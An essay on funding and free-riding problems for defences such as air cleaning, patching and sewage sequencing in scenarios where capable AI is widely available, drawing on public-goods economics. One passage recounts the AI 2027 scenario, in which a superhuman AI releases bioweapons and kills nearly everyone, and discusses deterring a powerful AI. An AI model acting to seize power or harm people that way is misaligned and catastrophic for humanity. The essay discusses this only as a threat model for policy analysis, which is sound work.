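# Will the defences be paid for? Public goods and free-riding in scenarios of widely available AI

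## The scenarios that rely on defence, and what they assume

In a defensive-diffusion scenario, almost anyone can use a highly capable AI system, but harm stays limited because protective measures spread along with the AI. The harm comes mostly from misuse. A system that writes good software can help someone break into a water company's controls, and one that is good at biology might help someone make a dangerous virus. Developers can keep such systems to themselves for a while, but some companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. In the scenario, most attacks fail because laboratories sequence sewage to catch unfamiliar pathogens early, building owners clean the indoor air, software makers repair flaws quickly, and utilities run equipment that is hard to break into.

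Writers on AI policy have put forward several versions of this scenario since 2024. They require a lot of equipment and labour, often in places that have little of either today. Even if the technology is excellent, someone has to buy, install and maintain it, and much of the benefit would go to people who never paid for it. For example, a landlord who filters the air in an office also protects the strangers who sit next to her tenants on the train home.

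The darker counterpart is the vulnerable-world scenario, in which widely available technology lets a few people cause mass harm that ordinary defences cannot stop. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some future discovery might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would almost certainly suffer it, unless states could police everybody closely and act together across borders. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. In *d/acc*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) quotes that passage as a case of extreme centralised control, and objects that the danger often comes from the centre. Both scenarios begin with many people having a dangerous capability, but they differ on whether defence can keep up. That depends partly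 on coverage, the share of people, rooms or machines that a defence protects. Even an excellent air filter leaves most people unprotected if only one building in fifty has it.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

Much of the framework comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which describes harm from AI as a chain: a developer builds a capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it dangerously, and this causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI target development and diffusion, for instance by filtering a model's answers. Adaptation targets the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

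Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write targeted phishing emails. The company under attack can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise the emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, which is defence. As a remedy, it can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that whatever the thief sells is worth less.

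They think society will need all this because restriction gets harder every year. By one estimate they cite, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A regulator who wanted to hold back a fixed level of capability would have to watch smaller and smaller actors, perhaps someday even individual citizens.

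Bernardi and colleagues say little about money. They recommend that governments, philanthropists and private entities set aside sufficient funds, but they don't say how to divide the cost among them. They do recognise why adaptation might stall. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its effects, and they say successful adaptation depends on institutions that can resolve collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each would rather leave it to the rest.

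Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, adds a timescale to the same observation about falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable current systems, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to take an interest in anyone with a large enough plot of land.

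Her alternative is to use the delay between a dangerous capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what is coming and could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks to expect, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and expand disease monitoring. Toner means this list as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Modest delays in release and better forecasts of what the next models can do would lengthen the buffer. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

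Toner mentions state and local governments, startups, established companies, individuals and organisations, but does not say which of them would pay. She proposes "investing", "stockpiling" and "scaling up" without saying who would do each, so a city council could not tell from her list whether it should budget for any of it. She also cautions that the buffer may be too short or the changes too hard to make, and she is not optimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

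Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more definite about who pays. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue against relying on nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. Their main evidence is the history of the internet. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, but nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found bugs better than people did. On balance these tools helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough, with fifteen-year-olds able to bring down major websites.

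Kapoor and Narayanan count it as a merit of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but this means others must bear them. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems that lack the capacity to defend themselves. They say that government has to legislate, allocate the funding and pass information to the many bodies that would do the work. They don't say how much funding this would take, and they doubt that the present US federal government is good at this kind of task. The earlier security tools are also a weaker precedent for the funding than for the technology. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, the cyberdefence industry largely paid for those tools, and it has poorly served the institutions they now worry about.

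Some writers who want resilience would still put conditions on the spread of AI. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They also call for investment in resilience, and make governments, security agencies and public institutions responsible for it.

### The d/acc version

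Buterin describes the scenario in the most technical detail. His programme, which he calls d/acc, for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration, aims to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that hurt them, without giving central authorities more power.

In July 2025 he applied it to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending a superhuman AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in 2030 and nearly everyone dies. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, complains that the story gives one side enormous new powers and leaves everybody else's defences about where they were. He lists what the other side could have by then:

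- filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light that clean the air in buildings;
- passive tests that tell people within hours that they carry an infection, and real-time sequencing that picks up viruses nobody has seen before;
- treatments that strengthen the immune system, more general than the Covid vaccines and easier to make locally;
- software with few exploitable bugs, because developers run highly capable bug-finding agents on their code before they release it.

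He estimates that the biological measures together would cut airborne disease transmission ten- to twentyfold. He expects some software bugs to survive, either because human intentions are hard to specify or because nobody bothers much about security in unimportant components. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than mainstream opinion in cybersecurity.

He requires less than full protection. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to try. This seems right for the adversary in *AI 2027*, but it applies poorly to a small terrorist group with little to lose. Against the kind of misuse Toner has in mind, the filters and sensors would have to stop the attack itself, which takes wider coverage than deterrence.

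Buterin acknowledges that readers may find some of these countermeasures feasible but unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, and writes that "in many cases I agree". His argument assumes the world of *AI 2027*, where an AI strong enough to cover the prairies with factories has a slightly weaker rival that can install lamps and filters. He does not say who would pay for the defences, though he sees natural markets for software that protects people from scams. For clean air and sequencing, he relies on "sufficient adoption" without explaining how it would come about.

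His essay of January 2025 describes what adoption would look like. It is 2042, and a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid disappears within two months. About 60% of people follow a basic protocol of putting on a mask if an air tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive. This is enough because heavy air filtering has already reduced transmission. At the start of the outbreak, most people do nothing and rely on the filters. The scenario is attractive but economically awkward, because it begins after the filters have been installed and shows a majority living comfortably with protection that they may or may not have helped to pay for.

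Buterin does propose one incentive in that essay, making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do something catastrophic. Owners would then have a reason to secure their equipment, and they would pay for the security themselves. The rule could do a lot to protect data centres and biological laboratories, but it is hard to see how it would improve the air in a school. The essay also discusses the funding of public goods, the economists' term for things that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can practically withhold from those who did not pay.

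Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers have worked d/acc into a longer scenario for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technology, with interviews and comments from Buterin and twelve others. The story runs to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it for criticism and stress-testing rather than as a prediction. For electricity, at least, the scenario explains where the money comes from. According to passages that a reader quoted beneath the launch post, local solar panels and batteries earn money by trading energy and stabilising the grid, and this income funds systems that also keep the power on when the grid fails. The same reader objected that storing days' worth of energy in batteries is currently prohibitively expensive.

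Where a defence also produces something that customers buy every day, this kind of arrangement may well work, and the builder needs no subsidy. But even in this part of the scenario, where the defence pays for itself, Petrini and Erkers foresee a gap in coverage. Under "Resilience Inequality", communities with money can afford several days of backup, while poorer regions remain vulnerable to grid failures.

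People close to the programme have noticed the wider problem. Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and similar projects, contributed to the Foresight scenario. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, under the heading "d/acc Has a Funding Problem", Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) call for a way to identify what actually reduces harm and direct capital to it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also thinks too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence in a world where powerful AI is cheap and widely available, and it asks for public investment.

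### Five premises

These versions differ in their adversaries and in their politics, but they share a skeleton. For the story to come out well, five things have to be true:

1. Capability spreads, so that many people can use AI systems with dangerous abilities.
2. The defences work when people use them as intended.
3. Someone funds them.
4. Someone installs them widely before attackers are ready.
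5. Someone maintains them.

These premises are easy to confuse because in ordinary speech "we have a defence" can mean any of the last four. For example, TRACTOR, a project of the US military's research agency DARPA, aims to translate old programs from the language C into Rust to get rid of a class of memory errors. If it succeeds completely, there will be a translation tool. A hospital that runs an old C program will still need money for the conversion, someone to do it and test it without interrupting care, and someone to maintain the new version for as long as the hospital uses it. Invention, funding, installation and maintenance are separate achievements, often with different people in charge of each. We can therefore accept that capability spreads and that the defences work, and still not know whether the hospital is safe. The question of who pays bears on the other three premises, which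 are that the defences are funded, installed and maintained.

The spread of capability is probably the least controversial of the five. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, was 5 to 22 months. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, so they only suggest that the gap has narrowed. The Singapore group, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also made societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda in 2026, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

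Evidence that the defences work is thinner. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to steer the Singapore document, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, keep working through it, recover afterwards and become less vulnerable to the next one. DNA screening, for example, helps a society resist an attack, and offline backups help it recover from one. They found that current efforts to build resilience are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against AI-related harm. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers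 currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Buterin's defences belong to a more advanced world, so this evidence does not refute him, but a government asked to pay for them today would have little evidence that they work.

The safety report outlines an explanation for the shortage of funding for resilience. The benefits of resilience are broad but diffuse, so each party has reason to invest less than would be good for everyone together. AI developers also bear only some of the potential costs of the risks they create. Bengio and colleagues describe a funding gap and list the commitments they found. OpenAI committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and the UK's AI Security Institute offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects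 that safeguard societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is much larger than the other commitments, but technical solutions to AI resilience are only one of the causes it covers. Most of the money in the smaller commitments goes to research, education and pilot projects. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, none of the commitments would put a filter in a classroom or pay a technician's wages at a water company. Bengio and colleagues leave open how much of the burden governments should carry.

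Installation and upkeep get even less attention. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all want many people to act soon, but they don't say how many hospitals or water companies would have to be ready, or by when. Upkeep hardly comes up. Bernardi and colleagues come closest to discussing it, since their cycle of adaptation includes checking whether a measure works once introduced, then expanding, changing or dropping it. But a measure can work well in its first year and fail later because filters clog, lamps dim, or the engineer who understood the backup system takes another job. A town that had bought every defence on Buterin's list would have to find money for them again in the next budget, quite possibly after several years in which nothing had happened.

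## Public goods and free-riding: why too little defence gets bought

Economists studied the problem of diffuse benefits, usually with examples like lighthouses and dykes, long before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised it. Their results give some idea of which defences people will buy unprompted, which they will leave to others, and how large the shortfall might be.

### Two tests for a good

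Economists sort goods by asking two questions. If one person's use leaves less for others, the good is rival. If the supplier can practically keep out people who have not paid, it is excludable. The answers give four types:

| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a face mask | Common-pool resource: a bed in an emergency ward that must admit everyone |
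| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a paid feed of news about cyberattacks | Public good: a public warning about a new virus |

Markets usually supply private goods well, because the person who pays gets the benefit, but they do badly with public goods, because people can benefit without paying. Some private purchases fall in between because they have externalities, which are costs or benefits for people who took no part in the decision.

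Defences fall into several of these types. A network that detects new viruses and warns everyone is close to a pure public good. An ultraviolet lamp that kills airborne microbes in an office is more like a club good, since everyone in the room breathes the same cleaner air and the landlord can charge them rent. It also has a positive externality, because the tenants infect fewer people outside the office. The owner of a patched server gets much of the benefit herself, but she also protects strangers, because criminals often attack through other people's badly secured machines. Once a software company has written a patch, an extra copy costs almost nothing, although every owner still has to spend time testing and installing it.

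A supplier can sometimes turn a public good into a club good by charging for access. For example, a company could send virus warnings only to cities that subscribe. This would raise money, but excluding the other cities would be wasteful, because warning one more city costs almost nothing. It would also be dangerous, because people in the unwarned cities would go on infecting people in the subscribing ones.

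### Ten cities and a warning network

Suppose ten cities could share a network that tests sewage for new viruses. It costs 100 and is worth 30 to each city. Together they would gain 300 by spending 100. But a city that built the network alone would pay 100 for a benefit of 30, so no city builds it.

The cities could split the bill at 10 each, leaving each 20 better off. But a council that expects the other nine to go ahead regardless does better by refusing, because it still gets the full 30 while the others pay about 11 each. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. If seven councils try it, the remaining three would have to pay more than 33 each for a benefit of 30, so the plan collapses.

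The economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule in 1954. People should keep adding to a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost, where "marginal" refers to the next unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The buyer of a private good compares her own benefit with the price, since nobody else can use the same unit. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its total benefit is the sum of each person's benefit.

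Suppose the ten cities can choose how many laboratories the network has, at a cost of 100 each. The first is worth 30 to each city, a second adds 20, a third 12 and a fourth 6. To all the cities together, the laboratories are worth 300, 200, 120 and 60. They should build three, because the third is worth more than it costs and the fourth is not. If each city decides for itself, they build none. Economists call this shortfall underprovision, which is supply below the level at which the last unit's cost equals its combined benefit to everyone.

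The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to find out what each city would gain. If a city's bill depends on its answer, the council has a reason to understate the benefit. In cybersecurity, even an honest organisation may not know how much it would gain. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, point out that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define a breach differently and many incidents go undetected or unreported. They argue that nobody can therefore know how much money to set aside for preventing future breaches.

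Ten cities might still reach a deal informally, but that is harder for ten thousand. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that larger groups are generally worse at providing shared benefits, because each member gets a smaller part of the gain, a single contribution makes a less noticeable difference, and organising everyone costs more.

Olson also noticed that a group does better if one member is large enough to pay alone. Suppose the tenth city is a metropolis that values each laboratory four times as much as the others do. The first laboratory is now worth 120 to it, so it builds one, and the other nine cities share a benefit of 270 for nothing. A second would be worth only 80 to it, so it stops at one, although the ten cities together would still do best with three. Olson described this as the small exploiting the great, and in 1966 he and Richard Zeckhauser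 applied the idea to military alliances such as NATO. A rich government might similarly pay for some of the defences in the scenario, but it would choose the amount to suit its own needs.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far, it has not mattered who builds the laboratories, because one city's spending is as good as another's. This is often untrue of defences. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can combine into a shared good:

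- **Sum:** the contributions add up. If many offices clean their air, each one reduces the spread of infection a little.
- **Weakest link:** only the smallest contribution counts. If an intruder can take over a whole network from any machine on it, the network is as secure as its worst machine.
- **Best shot:** only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories try to design a vaccine, people use the best one.

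Real defences usually mix these rules, but the pure cases make it easier to see who pays. Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and worse under best shot. A party that cuts its contribution under the weakest-link rule immediately damages the whole good, so it cannot easily leave the job to others, whereas under best shot everyone can wait for someone else to provide the good.

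The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer systems. In his model, each party decides how much effort to put into keeping a system working. It keeps adding effort until the value of the extra reliability, to that party alone, equals the cost of the effort. If v is what a working system is worth to it, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and P′ is the increase in the chance that the system works, the party stops where

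v × P′ = c

The best level of effort for the group as a whole depends on the sum of its members' values. When efforts add up, that level is where (v₁ + v₂) × P′ equals the lowest cost at which anyone can supply the effort. This is Samuelson's condition again, with reliability as the public good.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the results differ. Two companies share a system that works with probability x/(1 + x), where x is the effort that counts. Each unit of effort costs either company 1, and a working system is worth 9 to the smaller company and 16 to the larger. Acting alone, the smaller company would put in 2 units and the larger would put in 3.

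| How efforts combine | What the companies do separately | What would be best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The larger puts in 3, the smaller nothing; the system works 75% of the time | 4 units in total; 80% |
| Weakest link | At best, both put in 2; 67% | About 2.5 units each; 72% |
| Best shot | One company puts in all the effort; 75% if it is the larger | 4 units from one company; 80% |

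Under the sum rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Varian notes that this extreme result comes from his simple assumptions about what people value, so it is better read as a tendency. The party that does the work may also not be the one that can do it most cheaply. A hospital may care most about a flaw in its patient records system, while the software company could fix it far more cheaply. If the hospital's ratio of benefit to cost is still higher, the hospital does the work.

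Varian treats best shot as equivalent to the sum, but with these numbers best shot can also leave the work to the smaller company. If that company has already put in 2 units, the larger one would have to spend 3 to do better, and the improvement is worth only about 1.3 to it. So the larger company adds nothing, and the system works 67% of the time. Each company would prefer the other to do the work, so both may wait.

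The order of decisions matters too. If the efforts add up and the larger company decides first, it can put in nothing and rely on the smaller one to put in 2 units. This raises the larger company's expected gain from 9 to 10.7 but lowers the system's reliability from 75% to 67%. Varian shows that, when efforts add up, taking turns never makes the system more reliable than deciding at the same time, and can make it less reliable. A government that announces early that it will not pay for a defence may be doing something similar, if it expects others to pay instead.

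Under the sum rule, results get much worse as the group grows, which agrees with Olson's point about size. If 25 companies each value the system at 4, a single company would put in 1 unit, giving a 50% chance that the system works. The other 24 would add nothing, because that unit is already as much as each would have put in alone. But the best total for the 25 together is 9 units, which would raise the chance to 90%.

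In the weakest-link case, by contrast, if the 25 companies are identical and each contributes what it would have chosen alone, they reach the level that is best for the group, so there is no free-riding to correct. But real companies are not identical. Varian shows that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain one for which security is very expensive. A water company with two employees and old equipment may be trying just as hard as the others, but the neighbouring systems that rely on it still suffer.

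Weakest-link groups can also get stuck at a low level of effort. If each company in the table expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to act, because its own effort would be useless. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that every common level of effort from zero up to the amount the least interested party prefers can be stable. They say experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's suggestion that groups would naturally settle on the best of these levels.

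They also analyse intermediate cases with a formula in which each contribution g counts through an exponent ρ:

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary sum, and as ρ becomes very negative, it approaches the weakest link. Under the ordinary sum, a party gives less when others give more. When ρ is low enough, it gives more instead, because the others' contributions make its own more productive. For example, securing one machine in an office achieves much more once the others are secure.

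### What people did in experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that people free-ride far less than economists had traditionally predicted. It proposes that this is partly because of how contributions combine. If many real public goods depend more on the smallest contribution (the "weakest link") than on the total, people have less to gain by holding back.

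Researchers had people play games under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules, expecting free-riding to be least in weakest-link games and greatest in best-shot games. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When everyone had to choose at the same time, without seeing what others did, the players made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome. One reason taking turns helps in weakest-link games, according to Varian's analysis, is that the first player knows the second will match any effort up to the second player's own limit, so neither has to fear wasting effort that the other won't match.

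These results are encouraging for defences where a few organisations depend on each other and can see who has done their part, since they may cooperate quite well without anyone forcing them. The results are less encouraging for designing a vaccine or finding flaws in widely used software, which are closer to best-shot goods. The experiments also brought the players together in a game with a clear result, whereas a council that pays for virus detection may wait decades for an outbreak, and even then it may not know whether its own contribution helped.

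Hirshleifer used weakest links to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But the defences in the scenario have to be in place before the disaster, when it is much less obvious that anyone's survival depends on whether a building manager replaces a filter.

### When one firm's protection depends on another's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies a related problem, in which firms buy protection mainly for themselves but remain exposed to each other. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also receives bags from other airlines, usually with too little time to examine them. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, and neither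 airport inspected it.

Suppose two firms each face a catastrophic loss of 1,000. A firm without protection has a 0.2 chance of causing the loss to itself, and a 0.2 chance of causing it to the other firm. Protection costs 180 and stops a firm from causing either loss, but it cannot stop a loss that comes from the other firm. The expected costs are then as follows:

| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not protect |
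|---|---|---|
| **This firm protects** | 180 | 380 |
| **This firm does not protect** | 200 | 360 |

If the other firm buys protection, this firm's own protection costs 180 and saves an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so it is worth buying. If the other firm does not, it has a 0.2 chance of destroying this firm anyway. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a firm can suffer the catastrophe only once, so protection is then worth only 200 × 0.8 = 160, less than its cost.

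Two outcomes are therefore stable. Game theorists call them Nash equilibria because neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. Either both firms protect, at a cost of 180 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 360 each. Both prefer the first outcome, but a firm that expects the other not to protect won't protect either. A subsidy of slightly more than 20 to one firm would persuade it to protect whatever the other did. The other firm would then protect without a subsidy, because spending 180 would now save it 200. The subsidy would thus reduce their combined expected costs from 720 to 360.

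It does so only for a fairly narrow range of costs. With the same risks, but different prices for protection, the firms would behave as follows:

| Cost of protection | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | Both protect without help |
| 160 to 200 | Both protect or neither does |
| 200 to 360 | Neither protects, though both would be better off if both did |
| Above 360 | Neither protects, and it would not be worth the money |

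When protection costs between 200 and 360, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing whatever the other does, though both would gain from agreeing. If protection costs 250 and a subsidy persuades one firm to buy it, the other still refuses, because it would be paying 250 to avoid a loss of 200. The ten cities have the same problem, since no city wants to build the network even if it knows that the others are willing to contribute. Anyone counting on a subsidy to start a chain reaction therefore needs to know which range the defence's cost falls in.

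With more firms, the result depends on how harm spreads. Using the same probabilities, protection is worth about 163 to an airline with ten rivals that do not screen bags. This is close to the figure for one rival, because a bag goes to only one plane. A computer virus, however, can copy itself to every machine on a network, so protecting one machine when ten others are insecure is worth only about 21, and the value falls towards zero as the network grows. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that on a large enough network nobody can be sure of gaining from protection, however cheap it is, unless others protect too.

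Heal and Kunreuther (2007) show in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group of firms that could tip all the rest into protecting themselves is also the cheapest to persuade. A policymaker who can identify this group can therefore minimise both the number of firms to persuade and the cost of persuading them.

Vaccination works the other way round, because each person who gets vaccinated weakens other people's incentive to do the same. If a vaccine stops a disease completely, and people can catch the disease only from each other, a person has nothing to gain from the vaccine once everyone else has taken it. Some people will therefore get vaccinated and others will not, and persuading one person may lead another to stop bothering. Clean indoor air is probably similar. If filters in offices and trains make infections rare, a restaurant owner has less reason to buy one. Tipping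 seems more promising for connected computers than for airborne disease, although both involve externalities.

### Attackers who choose, and other work from 2026

Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a human attacker may look for an easier victim. This can lead people to buy too much of some kinds of protection. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected value. A company that makes itself harder to break into then diverts the attacker to its neighbours. This gives them a reason to spend more too, perhaps without making the group any safer.

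Bono thinks companies spend too little on combining what they know. He models the separate places where an attacker might get in, which he calls attack surfaces. If defenders cannot use what they learn at one surface to detect attacks at another, they spread their effort more thinly as the number of surfaces grows, and in the worst case it becomes irrelevant. If they can use the information everywhere, the attacker gains nothing from having more surfaces to attack. A company can connect the signals from its own systems, but it needs information from other companies to detect a campaign against a hundred of them. Bono expects too little of this information to be provided because it is a public good.

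He says he has not formally derived this combination of too much private defence and too little sharing. It follows from his model together with the usual reasoning about public goods. Sharing also has limits. If criminals get in through a trusted supplier's software, information from other victims may help catch what they do next, but it does not stop the original break-in from spreading.

Whether companies overspend or underspend on their own protection depends on how that protection affects everyone else. Kunreuther and Heal mention LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it protects other owners too, and people buy too few. A visible alarm may send the thief to the next car. Patching a machine that criminals would have used to reach others is more like LoJack. When a company secures its own systems and the attacker can easily go elsewhere,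 the effect is more like that of a visible alarm.

Dykstra and Yurcik put more weight on underspending. They compare cybersecurity to vaccination and disease surveillance, where one person's precautions protect others and private buyers spend too little. An attacker tries the same methods on many targets and learns what works, while each organisation sees only the attacks on itself. They want a national system to collect data on attacks and test which defences reduce them, much as public health agencies do for diseases, and argue that government coordination is economically necessary. The economics supports their view that the market will undersupply such a system, but doesn't show that a government would fund the right amount.

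In finance, the concern is that many firms may soon use AI agents (systems that take actions for their users) built on the same underlying model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, models firms whose failures can spread to one another. It finds that each firm invests too little in prevention, and that the shortfall is proportional to how far a failure at that firm could spread. The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the real shortfall. But if the result holds, the most connected firms, whose failures do the most damage, would have the largest shortfalls.

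In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) extends the argument to preparing for AI accidents and misuse in general. He observes that the benefits of preparedness are spread across many people, while the costs fall on those who would have to slow development, restrict what they release, or pay for standby capacity. He also describes how preparedness decays. Warning indicators need continuous staffing and data. Without steady funding, they become occasional check-ins that warn nobody, which makes them look even less worth funding.

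### Public goods that people supply anyway

The main objection to this gloomy picture is that many public goods are provided without taxes. Volunteers write open-source software that companies everywhere use. Donations pay for most of the lifeboat service around Britain and Ireland. Advertisers paid for broadcast radio, which anyone with a receiver could hear. Ronald Coase showed in 1974 that private owners had run many English lighthouses and collected fees from ships at the ports, although the lighthouse had long been the textbook example of something only governments would provide.

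Olson explained many such cases by what economists call bundling. Organisations attract members by selling them something private, such as insurance or a professional journal, and spend part of the income on a shared goal. Petrini and Erkers rely on bundling for the home batteries in the Foresight scenario. The browser companies in Kapoor and Narayanan's history also had a private reason to pay for security, because they wanted people to keep using their browsers.

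The objection is right about these cases, and it holds when the payer's own benefit covers the cost. Suppose an air cleaner costs 100 and is worth 110 to an office, because fewer employees call in sick, and another 200 to people outside. The office will buy it without any contribution from the outsiders. But the office won't buy a second air cleaner at the same price if it is worth only 60 to the office and 100 to outsiders, even though the total benefit of 160 exceeds the cost. Bundling can therefore produce a lot of a public good and still leave too little of it. People buy according to their private benefit, which may have little to do with where the public benefit is greatest.

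Bundling also requires that customers cannot easily buy the private part by itself. If an insurer adds 5% to its premiums to fund a shared warning system, a rival can sell the same insurance without the extra charge, and customers who care only about their own cover will switch. The lighthouse owners avoided this problem because ships had to use ports, where the owners had legal authority to collect their fees. Their success is good evidence that private operators can run a public good, but weaker evidence that they can fund one without the state's help.

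Donors and volunteers do not have this problem, because they care about the result, enjoy the work or want recognition. They are most reliable when the sums are moderate and the work is visible or interesting. Many people would rather write a clever security tool than install updates at a hospital. Voluntary cooperation is also more likely in small groups, particularly if each member knows that the plan will fail without her. If the network will go ahead only if all ten cities contribute 10, no council can expect to benefit without paying.

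This last arrangement works only if people know how much is enough. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players could avert a catastrophe if they contributed enough between them. When the players were uncertain about the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. Nobody yet knows with much confidence what share of buildings needs clean air, or how many utilities must be secure, before an AI-assisted attack would fail. A contributor to these defences therefore cannot tell whether her money will bring the total up to the threshold, leave it short, or pay for something others would have covered anyway.

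## Metagenomic surveillance: a warning system with almost no private buyer

The ten cities and their shared laboratories were invented, but a small network like theirs already operates in the United States. It uses metagenomic surveillance, sequencing all the genetic material in a sample so analysts can find unknown pathogens as well as known ones. Charities pay for most of the network.

### How sequencing finds a virus nobody is looking for

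Most disease surveillance uses PCR, a test in which short pieces of DNA stick only to a matching stretch of a pathogen's genome. The test then copies that stretch until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but laboratories must know the sequence before they can make the test. If a virus is so new that the pieces don't stick to it, the result is negative no matter how much of the virus is in the sample. An attacker could also design a virus to avoid the sequences that laboratories usually look for.

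Metagenomic sequencing does not need a target:

1. Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant, waste from an aircraft's toilets, or swabs from people's noses.
2. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA, whatever organism it came from, and breaks it into short fragments.
3. A sequencing machine reads the fragments. Each result is called a read.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags anything dangerous or strange.
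5. Analysts investigate the flagged reads, and a laboratory tests again to confirm what they find.

The fourth step is the hard one, because plenty of harmless material in sewage is also missing from the databases. A sequence is more suspicious if it resembles a family of dangerous viruses without matching any member, if it is unfamiliar and becoming more common every week, or if it joins pieces that do not occur together in nature, which suggests genetic engineering. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio looks for these joins and then reconstructs the genome around them. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* recounts how this method found an engineered cytomegalovirus in sewage. The virus turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine research at one of the sites.

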